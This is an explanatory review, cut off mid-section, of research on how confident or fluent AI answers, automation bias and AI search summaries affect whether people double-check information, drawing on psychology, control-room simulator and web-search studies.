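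People can also spend too long on questions they will never answer. In *It's Time to Opt Out*, Ackerman (2026) re-examined data from 44 people who had answered some problems and pressed "don't know" on others. They spent an average of 44 seconds on problems they gave up on and 26 seconds on problems they answered. They could have used some of the time they spent on the problems they gave up on to work on ones they had a better chance of solving.

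Bad experiences may make people search longer too. *The role of confidence in regulating pre-decisional information search in sample-based decisions* reports an experiment in which people who received distorted feedback collected more information than a control group and needed more evidence to reach the same confidence. A user who has caught an assistant in a serious mistake might start checking answers that don't need it.

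A confident answer could help people who search mainly for reassurance, as long as the answer is reliable. If the first tip had convinced the bettors to stop buying more, they would have saved about €1,000 in play money, provided that it was still the most reliable tip.

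## Why does confident, fluent wording make people feel sure?

People often stop searching once they feel sure enough, so wording that makes them surer without making the answer more accurate could end a search too early. Psychologists have studied three ways this might happen: easily read text can seem truer, confident speakers can seem to know more, and people can see confidence in a machine that has expressed none. Nearly all of their experiments measure what people believe or how sure they feel, so they can test whether a confident answer makes people feel sure but not whether that feeling leads them to skip checking it.

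### Ease of reading

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in colours that are easy to read on white, such as blue or red, and others were in paler colours such as yellow. Students judged the paler statements true about as often as chance, and the clearer ones more often. Colour has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so the students seem to have taken ease of reading as a sign of truth.

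The effect of colour contrast on how true statements seem was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, and may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce a related 2008 finding that statements seem truer when clear print unexpectedly follows faint print. In two online studies, people read the clear statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published ones, the contrast effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

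Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and its effect is larger. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they meet it again, by about 0.49 standard deviations across 70 studies (Dechêne and colleagues, 2010). A later review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The effect is another reason to doubt the value of asking an assistant "are you sure?" If it repeats its answer, the answer may feel truer just because the user has read it twice.

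Using ease of reading as a guide to truth makes sense if true statements are easier to read. In the first of five experiments in *Truth feels easy*, people found true statements easier to read than false ones. Someone who has learned this link might reasonably believe what reads easily, but an assistant's wrong answers can read just as easily as its right ones.

Thompson and colleagues (2011) asked people to give the first answer that came to mind on a reasoning problem, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider. The stronger this "feeling of rightness", the less time people spent rethinking and the less often they changed their answer. Answers that came quickly also tended to feel more right. These are correlations, and they concern answers people thought of themselves, so they may not hold for answers people read on a screen.

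Easy-to-read type is a weak explanation for why people believe AI answers. In a well-known 2007 experiment, people solved more trick maths problems when the type was hard to read, which seemed to show that harder reading encourages thinking. But Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many problems people solved. Clear, well-organised prose may matter more, but these experiments didn't vary it.

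### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Someone who says "definitely" often does know more than someone who says "I think so". People use confidence to judge how much someone knows, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004) asked people to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme estimates than his results justified. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more.

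People can change their minds when they see a confident speaker make a mistake. Tenney and colleagues (2007) had people judge the credibility of witnesses in a fictional trial. A witness who had been sure of a detail that turned out to be wrong lost more credibility than one who had been unsure of it, and could even end up seeming the less credible of the two. People were judging how well each witness's confidence matched their accuracy, as well as the confidence itself, because a witness who is unsure about the right things is useful.

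An assistant's users can make the same correction only if they discover its mistakes. In some tasks, they discover them without checking. A programmer sees that the code doesn't run, and a tourist finds that the museum is closed. But a patient who follows the assistant's advice to take ibuprofen with sertraline, and has no bleed, doesn't discover that the advice was a mistake.

When a task doesn't reveal mistakes, users find them mainly by checking, and they may check confident answers least. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant gives someone 100 hedged answers, 30 of them wrong, and 100 confident ones, 10 of them wrong. The user checks 40 of the hedged answers and 5 of the confident ones, choosing at random within each group. On average, the user finds 12 mistakes among the hedged answers, but has a 58% chance of finding none among the confident ones. The user therefore learns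 much less about how reliable the confident answers are than about the hedged ones.

### Confidence that people see in a machine

An answer may seem confident just because a machine gave it. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments with 52 to 113 people each. In the first, people looked for a faint striped pattern hidden in one of two noisy images. They then watched another agent do the task and rated how confident it seemed in each choice, from 0 to 100. The agent was supposedly another person for half the trials and a robot for the other half, but the same formulas generated the accuracy and speed of both.

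Observers rated the robot as more confident. They did so again when both agents responded with machine-like speed, and when the researchers removed the pictures and changed "robot" to "computer algorithm".

| What observers watched | Average confidence they saw in the "person" | Average confidence they saw in the "robot" or "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern, at human speed | 45.7 | 54.2 |
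| Finding a pattern, at machine speed | 52.1 | 64.2 |
| Finding a pattern, with no pictures of the agents | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 59.1 | 63.2 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 70.3 | 69.9 |

The gap was only about four points on the population questions, which are the closest to what people ask a chatbot. For emotions, a more subjective matter, the difference was not significant overall. Observers gave slightly higher ratings to whichever agent they had watched second.

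Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people expect machines to be good at spotting patterns but not at reading faces. To test whether such expectations affect how confident a machine seems, they showed people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and revealed after each choice whether it was correct. They then made both algorithms equally accurate and stopped giving feedback. People still rated the algorithm that had started out better as more confident, by 58.9 to 55.1. Beliefs about accuracy therefore affect how confident a machine seems. But a 25-point difference in accuracy produced a gap of less than four points in perceived confidence, so these beliefs may not fully explain why the robot seemed more confident in the earlier experiments. The robot's lead also shrank as people watched more choices.

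In another experiment, people made a choice, saw an agent's advice and could then switch. They switched more often after contrary advice from an "algorithm" than from a "person", even though the two were equally accurate. This may be partly because they saw the machine as confident, but the researchers didn't ask these participants how confident the adviser seemed. Participants also rated the algorithm as more competent, which could explain the switching just as well.

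None of these agents wrote anything, so the difference cannot come from wording. If it carries over to chatbots, it would contribute to the presence effect, and softer phrasing would remove only the confidence that phrasing had added. Whether it carries over is uncertain because the researchers planned the first five experiments between December 2022 and April 2023, when chatbots were new to most people, and experience since then may have changed what people expect of a machine.

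### How an AI's confidence reaches its users

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether seeing a machine as confident leads people to feel confident themselves. In their study, 270 people predicted from details such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI program, then another 40 alone. In the middle round they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the program's, so any change in their confidence had to come from what they had seen on earlier questions.

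The program was right 80% of the time and showed an average confidence of 80%. People's average confidence moved closer to that figure during the middle round, and was still closer in the last round than at the start. Their accuracy, about 64% over the three rounds, did not improve. In the middle round, 201 of the 270 people were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the program, so moving towards the program's confidence meant becoming more overconfident.

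People who had the program as an adviser also gave a final answer after seeing its prediction. Their average confidence in these final answers was about 3 points from the program's, compared with 8 points for their first answers. Feedback weakened the program's effect on people's confidence in their own judgments. Among those who learned after every question whether they had been right, confidence was not significantly closer to the program's in the last round than at the start. Li and colleagues note that people often make decisions without such feedback.

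The experiment had no group that worked with a less confident program, so the cause is harder to establish. The program didn't simply make everyone surer, since some people who began above 80% came down. But unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway. The program showed its confidence as a percentage, so the result may not apply to words such as "definitely".

PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which people felt less confident in their decisions and switched answers more often when they thought their partner was a machine, although they performed just as well. Feeling less sure might lead people to check more, or to leave the decision to the machine.

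In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan events such as a camping trip, and randomly chose about half to receive a written plan from ChatGPT for two of the four events. Receiving a plan made people more confident in the AI. The researchers conclude that it also made them more confident in themselves, but the evidence for this is weak. Self-confidence did not differ overall between the groups, and the conclusion rests on a subtler pattern in the ratings that was only just significant (p = 0.042). The advice also did not change people's confidence when they later planned another event alone. Li and colleagues did find a lasting change, and the results differ perhaps because ChatGPT's plans came with no stated level of confidence for people to adopt.

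This study also comes closest to measuring checking. The researchers removed three important steps from each AI plan without telling anyone. People who received the plans included 18% of the missing steps in their own, compared with 25% for people who planned alone. Colombatto and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not check the AI's output thoroughly. That may be so, but people can read a plan carefully and still not notice that a step is missing, and those who planned alone could think of a step without checking anything.

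### Hedged, neutral and emphatic answers

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and opinions by moving a slider from 0 to 100. They then read an AI response and could move the slider again. The researchers used a language model to write hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral and emphatic ("undoubtedly") versions of each response without changing the underlying content. They also made short and detailed versions.

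Neutral wording was the most persuasive. Neutral responses moved people 5.8 points further towards the AI's position than hedged ones did, and emphatic responses moved them 3.4 points further. Neutral responses also made people more likely to change sides than hedged ones did, while emphatic responses had no significant effect on this. The difference between neutral and emphatic wording is modest and might not hold up in another experiment, but there is no sign here that adding "undoubtedly" to a plain statement makes people believe it more.

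The clearest difference was between responses that hedged and responses that didn't. Wu and colleagues found that their language model left out words such as "might" unless asked to include them, so an ordinary AI answer may already be about as persuasive as tone can make it. A company that removed boastful phrases would probably do little to change this unless it also added doubt where doubt was justified.

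Detailed responses moved people 3.7 points further than short ones. The detailed versions contained more facts, statistics and citations, which are good reasons to change one's mind if they are accurate, so the difference is not purely an effect of style. People who were unsure at the start moved further than people with firm beliefs. A patient who has never heard of drug interactions is likely to start out unsure.

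People were right to believe the AI on the factual claims, since its answers to those were always correct. The share of claims that people judged correctly rose from 63% to 80% after they read its responses. Hedging therefore made people less likely to reach correct answers. It might have protected them from wrong answers, but the experiment included none. The experiment also didn't record whether a neutral answer made anyone less likely to consult another source.

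### Overestimating one's own performance

People who use an assistant may also misjudge how well they have done with it. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a 2025 news report from a Finnish research institute, describes two experiments in which about 500 people solved logic problems from a law school admission test. People who used ChatGPT did better, but they overestimated how well they had done. Those who knew more about AI overestimated themselves more, which suggests that technical knowledge alone does not prevent the error.

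Most of the ChatGPT users sent no more than one prompt per question, and the researchers conclude that these users trusted the answers blindly. Counting prompts can't establish this, because users may have worked through the logic themselves before accepting an answer. The experiments also didn't compare confident and cautious wording, so they can't show that ChatGPT's tone caused the overestimation.

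Part of the problem may not be specific to AI. *Mind or Machine?* describes how people who look things up with an ordinary search engine become overconfident in their own knowledge, as if they had already known what they found online. To find out how much an assistant adds to this overconfidence, researchers would need to compare its users with people who searched the web, not only with people who worked alone.

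## What did research on automation find about people who stop cross-checking?

Most experiments on confident wording recorded what people believed, but not whether they checked it. In research on automation, psychologists have long studied pilots, control-room operators and students in simulators who work with computers that are usually right. Some of these experiments did measure checking, by recording which readings people opened before they accepted the computer's advice.

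Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate warrants. Automation bias means relying on a computer's advice instead of weighing all the available information. Both can lead people to make omission errors, where they fail to act because the computer raised no alarm, and commission errors, where they follow wrong advice. The patient who takes ibuprofen with sertraline because an assistant said "yes" makes a commission error. If the patient had asked only about the dose, and the reply hadn't mentioned other medicines, failing to ask a pharmacist would be an omission error.

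### Missed failures and wrong prompts

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people watch an automated system for failures while doing other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were substantially worse at noticing failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. They could evidently recognise failures but missed them when other work competed for their attention. Someone who asks a chatbot a quick question during a busy day may be in a similar position.

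In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) looked at wrong prompts as well as missing ones. Eighty students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the aided students' response rates were far below those of students who relied on the flight instruments alone. The instruments were correct even when the computer was wrong, so the aided students could have used them to catch its errors.

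An imperfect aid can still be worth having. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on an aircraft. Pilots made considerably more correct decisions with accurate advice than with no advice. With inaccurate advice, they did worse than they did alone, mainly because they followed it even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Inaccurate advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response as well as naming the problem.

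### Counting the checks

You can't tell from a wrong decision alone whether someone skipped a check or misread its result. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey separated these possibilities in 2008 with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, a computer aid named the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers worked out which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, then counted how many of those readings each participant opened. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it, and these participants had generally not verified the aid's diagnoses properly.

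Manzey and colleagues used a later version of the simulation, in which each reading stayed hidden until the operator clicked on it and then appeared for 10 seconds. They trained 56 engineering students, then gave 42 of them an aid and left 14 to diagnose faults alone. They warned the 42 that the aid could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid was right 18 times in a row before it made a mistake.

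During that run, the students opened 93.5% of the readings they needed. They opened 97.6% when two readings were enough, and completed 91.1% of the necessary steps when they also had to adjust the system to rule out another fault. Over time, they opened fewer readings that were useful but not essential, while their essential checks held steady. A researcher counting every click would have seen checking decline and might have called it complacency, but the students had mostly learned which checks they could skip.

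The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students who had the aid accepted it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Only seven of the 18 had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to see that the aid was wrong.

Students still did better overall with the aid. Those who had it diagnosed nearly all the other faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those working alone. Over all 19 faults, students were correct about 98% of the time with the aid and 91% without it. People can therefore be much worse at catching an aid's rare mistake and still make fewer mistakes in total.

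### Looking without noticing

Students who caught the aid's mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, as if they had noticed that something didn't fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual, which suggests that the 11 who checked everything and still went wrong didn't knowingly choose the aid over the contrary readings.

Manzey and colleagues tested this more directly with another 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had checked and what they showed. Of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis, six had skipped a necessary reading and five had opened all the necessary ones. Four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen, and three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one. The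 fifth knew what the readings showed and followed the aid anyway.

Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, all but four could recall every necessary reading. The researchers conclude that people can look at contrary evidence without taking it in. This conclusion is based on very few people, and a reading that exposes a mistake may also be easier to remember, but the conclusion fits the timing evidence from the earlier group.

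These students would look like careful checkers in a log of page visits. Similarly, a patient could open the NHS page on ibuprofen expecting to find the same advice the assistant gave, and scroll past sertraline on the list.

### After the aid makes a mistake

Half of the 88 students had seen the aid give one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. In the groups that worked with the aid for longer, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. This gap is much smaller than the gap in mistakes, so perhaps the early failure also made students pay closer attention to what they opened.

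One failure sharply reduced the students' trust in the aid, and trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed close to complete even as trust returned. A survey that measured only trust would have missed this lasting change in their behavior.

A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow a wrong one. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and three of 22 did after 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This counts against the idea that every correct answer makes people a little more careless. But the sessions lasted hours, and people may become complacent over months or years of real use.

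What people learn from a failure may also depend on its type. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training and only told the others that failures might occur. The first group later monitored the system more carefully for faults the alarm had missed and made fewer omission errors, but they didn't check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly or make fewer commission errors. By analogy, a user who catches an assistant inventing a citation might become careful about citations but still accept its medical advice.

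### Alarms that show how certain they are

The aids in these experiments gave diagnoses without a level of certainty. Likelihood alarms include one, so they are the closest precedent for an assistant's expressed confidence.

An ordinary alarm has one threshold. Designers often set it low so that it misses few real faults, but this produces many false alarms, and operators may start to ignore them. A likelihood alarm adds at least one more threshold, so that weaker evidence of a fault triggers an amber warning and strong evidence triggers a red alarm.

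In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk summarise a 2014 experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey that compared likelihood alarms with binary ones. Sixty people ordered supplies for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system inspected 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. Half the participants could click to see a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty, while the others had to decide from the alarm alone.

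| Signal | How often the container was faulty | Repaired, when checking was impossible | Checked, when checking was possible | Repaired without checking, when checking was possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 43% | about 70% | 92% | 1% |
| Amber warning | 29% | 31% | 92% | 1% |
| Red alarm in the graded system | 88% | 99% | 37% | 63% |

People checked the uncertain signals nearly every time and the high-confidence ones about a third of the time. This was sensible because a wrong decision lost them two points, so checking a red alarm saved an average of only 0.25 points, compared with about 0.58 for an amber warning. Checking also took time away from the ordering task, where each correct order earned 1.5 points.

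Both systems signalled a fault 68 times, and 39 of those signals were false. Assuming people couldn't tell true signals from false ones of the same colour, users of the graded system checked an estimated 89% of the false signals and 65% of the true ones. Users of the ordinary alarm checked true and false signals at the same rate, because every alarm looked the same. Users of the graded system made about nine fewer checks, and about eight of those would only have confirmed a real fault. Participants who could check made no more wrong decisions with the graded system than with the ordinary one. Users of the graded system also completed more orders.

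This result gives some support to the idea that an assistant could direct people's checks by showing how certain it is. But the red alarms really were more accurate, and participants had learned what the colours meant in 60 practice rounds, with a sound after each wrong decision. The experiment therefore shows how people use confidence that is informative and familiar, but it doesn't separate the effect of wording from the effect of accuracy.

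The advantage may also disappear when checking takes more effort. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey reported two further studies in which graded alarms had no benefit over ordinary ones once checking took more effort. This matters for chatbots because a web search takes much longer than a click on a picture. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) likewise found no benefit from giving student pilots a three-level alert for air traffic conflicts instead of a two-level one.

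Finer grades may not help much either. Wiczorek and colleagues gave some of their 44 participants a system with three kinds of alert, which were right 88%, 50% and 18% of the time. Participants couldn't check the containers, and on average they made repairs after all 16 of the strongest alerts, 12 of the 18 middle ones and one of the 34 weakest. They made fewer wrong decisions than people with two kinds of alert, but compared with an ordinary alarm, the graded systems reduced unnecessary repairs, not missed faults. The researchers suspect that people had simplified the grades into "act" and "ignore". Users of an AI assistant might do the same with "almost certainly", "probably" and "possibly".

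How often people check a system depends on the kind of mistake it tends to make as well as how certain it appears. Wiczorek and Meyer found in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* that when the risk seemed high, people rechecked more often if the system was prone to false alarms, both after an alarm and when there was none. An assistant that often warns of nonexistent dangers might likewise lead people to check its reassurances.

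### How much checking is enough?

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch can't look at all of them all the time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. Suppose a gauge shows each fault for 10 seconds, and the operator's other duties make one quick look every 30 seconds the best schedule. An operator who follows that schedule will miss two-thirds of the faults. On this view, researchers can call someone complacent only if they know how often that person should have looked and find that the person looked less often.

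This is a serious problem for experiments that recorded only missed failures. People in the 1993 study missed more failures when they had other work, but they may have been right to give that work some of their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) answers part of the objection by attributing complacency to how people divide their attention rather than to simple carelessness. Complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one, affects experts as well as beginners, and does not disappear with simple practice.

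The check-counting studies address the objection more directly, because they compare what people opened with what they needed to open, but they don't fully resolve it. Their standard was the set of readings that would confirm a diagnosis. The best amount of checking also depends on how often the aid is wrong, how serious a mistake would be and how long a check takes. A student who skipped one reading in 15 had disobeyed the instruction to check, but may still have checked enough for an aid that was wrong once in 19 diagnoses.

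The word "overreliance" can mislead in a similar way. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that it suggests a single cause for errors that have several, and so encourages remedies, such as training, that address only some of those causes. Telling people to rely less on the aid might have helped the students who skipped readings, but it is less clear that it would have helped those who opened every reading and failed to take it in.

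### From control rooms to chatbots

Chatbot users probably miss contrary evidence as the operators did, since this requires only a hurried reader who trusts the answer. Having other work to do probably affects them in the same way. However, the checking rates above 90% are more likely to show what people can do in good conditions than what they do at home. Students in the life-support simulation had hours of training, clear instructions to verify, and readings one click away that could settle the matter. A patient using a chatbot has none of these, and may not know which page to open or what to look for on it.

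Operators also faced the same kinds of fault repeatedly, with an aid whose reliability they could learn. The life-support students knew their aid was good but imperfect. In the experiment with three kinds of alert, the researchers told participants how often each kind was right. Chatbot users don't get 60 practice rounds to learn how often "probably" turns out to be right. They may also ask about a drug interaction one day and a concert refund the next, and the assistant may be much more reliable on one subject than the other. The 1993 experiment suggests that varying reliability can keep people alert, but users who rarely discover the assistant's mistakes are unlikely to notice the variation.

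## Do people search less once an AI has answered?

People open fewer websites when an AI answer appears above their search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this on people's own everyday searches, using AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google puts on many of its results pages. The researchers recruited 1,065 Chrome users in the United States, who each installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 people, the extension hid every summary and moved the other results up to fill the gap, while 396 people saw Google as usual. More than 95% of the people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

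Google had a summary to offer for about 42% of searches.

| | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, when Google had a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no click, when Google had a summary | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, when Google had no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no click, when Google had no summary | 50% | 47% |

These clicks are visits to outside websites, not counting adverts. The summaries cut them by 38% and made searches without a click a third more common. In a revised analysis, Agarwal and Sen found that clicks fell by 39.8% and searches without a click rose by 34.5%. When Google produced no summary, the extension had nothing to hide, and the two groups clicked about equally often. Both groups also made about the same number of searches, so people who saw summaries didn't make up for the missing visits by searching more.

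Nearly all of the drop came from searches where the summary was at the top of the page. In those searches, people made 0.32 clicks per search with the summary and 0.60 without it. Summaries further down made no difference. But Google chose where to put each summary, so the kinds of question may also have differed between the two positions. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that in the revised analysis the drop was clear for searches that sought information, but not detectable for searches for a particular website or something to buy, though there were fewer of those.

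The summaries had a larger effect on people over 37 and on people who felt comfortable using AI tools. They reduced clicks by about 0.27 per search among people who trusted AI information and by about 0.19 even among less trusting people, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two groups were equally satisfied with Google, at about 4 out of 5, and gave it equal marks for the quality of its information and the ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take visitors away from publishers without improving search for users. The ratings are less informative about checking, because people who believed a wrong summary would have had no reason to mark Google down.

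The researchers sent the remaining 295 people to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. They made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people who used Google as usual, counting searches with and without summaries. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search. However, many people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed rated their satisfaction at only about 2.9 out of 5. Because those who stayed may have differed from those who left, the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

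Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the browsing records of 900 American adults. In March 2025, they clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to those without. The summaries were not randomly assigned. Google summarised 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 18% of all searches, and people might click less after asking such questions even without a summary.

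The field experiment suggests this is a small problem. With the summaries hidden, people clicked almost as often after searches that would have produced one (0.61) as after other searches (0.66). If the same was true of the people Pew followed, the summaries themselves caused most of the gap in their clicks.

### Is a lost click a lost check?

People click both to get answers and to check them, so a drop in clicks may not mean that they are checking less. The field experiment's figures are consistent with opposite conclusions.

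People made 61 clicks per 100 searches with the summaries hidden and 38 with them shown. If every click was a check, checking fell. But the 61 clicks were spread over 46 searches, and if the first click in each was to get an answer, only the other 15 could have been checks. With the summaries shown, all 38 clicks could have been checks if the summary had already answered the question. On these assumptions, checking more than doubled, from 15 to 38.

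Neither extreme is likely, because some people scroll past a summary to reach a particular website, and some people without a summary find their answer in the snippet of text under a link. But the calculation shows that we can't tell from clicks alone whether people checked less. Agarwal and Sen also found that, after clicking, people with and without summaries spent about as long on the websites and left them quickly about as often. These results give no sign that the summaries removed only certain kinds of visits.

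Clicks on the links inside an AI answer are a better measure of whether people check it, because someone who opens a link can compare the answer with its source. People rarely open these links. In the records that Pew Research Center studied, they clicked a link in the AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. In the field experiment, such links accounted for about 8% of all clicks.

Chatbot users may also rarely check sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine AI systems and judge their accuracy, without mentioning the references. Even on ChatGPT, where rates were highest, the students hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers, with ratings above 4 out of 5.

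These students had been asked to judge accuracy, so they had more reason than most users to open a source. But there were only 12 students, and they could have judged the answers to some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, from what they already knew. The rates may also understate how much the students checked. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so if the 12% is a share of references, they clicked about one per answer, which might be plenty.

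### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied what people do when nearly all of an AI's answers are wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Little text online mentions such details, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always made up an answer. It is a weaker model than GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often got the same questions right, except for the hardest one. The experiments therefore test how people respond to wrong answers, but can't show how often an assistant would mislead them.

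In one experiment (Study 1b), people who could ask an AI for help said "I don't know" or left the answer blank on 3% of questions, compared with 44% for people without AI.

Three later experiments added a financial incentive for some people, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither won nor lost money if they declined to answer. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it.

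| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (AI answer appears unasked) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 (AI answer appears unasked) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

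Study 2 also asked people how confident they were in each answer. With no money at stake, average confidence was about 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. People without AI were right 28% of the time, so their average confidence was close to their accuracy. People with AI were right 10% of the time.

In Study 3, people who could lose money were somewhat more careful. They asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, said "I don't know" more often and got more answers right. But they still answered far too many questions. Under these rules, guessing pays only if the guess is more likely right than wrong. By the averages in the table, people with AI in Study 3 would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and people without it about 3 cents. Someone who feels 76% sure would expect to gain by answering, so the rewards could help only people who already doubted the AI.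 Larger losses might lead more people to doubt it, but the researchers didn't test any.

In Study 4, people saw AI answers they hadn't requested, as they do on search engines, so its results are the most relevant to search engines. People declined to answer about as rarely as they had when they could choose whether to ask the AI, so the effect doesn't depend on that choice.

The participants didn't know that the AI's advice was usually wrong. If the assistants they use at home are right about most things, following this one was a reasonable bet. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly when the advice was so often wrong, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested what happens when the AI is usually right. There is better evidence that the AI hurt people's performance, because those who had it got fewer questions right than those who had only their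 memories. Some of them must have given up a right answer, or never tried to recall one, because the AI offered something else.

Participants in these experiments could answer "I don't know", which ended the question. At home, the same answer might lead someone to search, but the researchers didn't record whether anyone looked elsewhere. The results therefore concern a step that usually comes before checking, when people notice that they don't know enough. A patient who feels sure about ibuprofen after reading a reply sees no reason to look further. The experiments also compared a wrong answer only with no answer, so a wrong answer from a friend or a website might have had the same effect. They didn't vary how certain the AI sounded.

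### Following the AI on reasoning problems

People can independently verify some answers by working them out, without consulting any source. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but a little arithmetic gives 5 cents.

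Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved problems either alone or with the option of consulting a chatbot. The researchers secretly controlled whether the chatbot's answer was right. People consulted it on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than those working alone when its answer was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had led them to make mistakes. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accepted 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

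Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were both paid for right answers and told after each problem how they had done. People were more likely to follow the AI if they trusted AI more or enjoyed effortful thinking less.

The term may overstate what the experiments show. People rejected 20% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7% of its right ones, so they evidently scrutinised some answers. Others may have worked through a problem and made a mistake that led them to agree with the chatbot, which would look the same in the results as not thinking at all. But the drop of 15 points means many people accepted answers they would have rejected, or never thought of, working alone.

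### Skipping a source that is one click away

A video experiment comes closer to counting how often people check an AI's answers, because the researchers recorded both what people asked the AI and what they watched. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) gave 917 people questions about three topics, including the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Each answer was in one of three short YouTube clips on the screen. Some people had only the clips, while others also had an AI assistant that had processed them. Some of those people had an assistant that was accurate for two rounds and then gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

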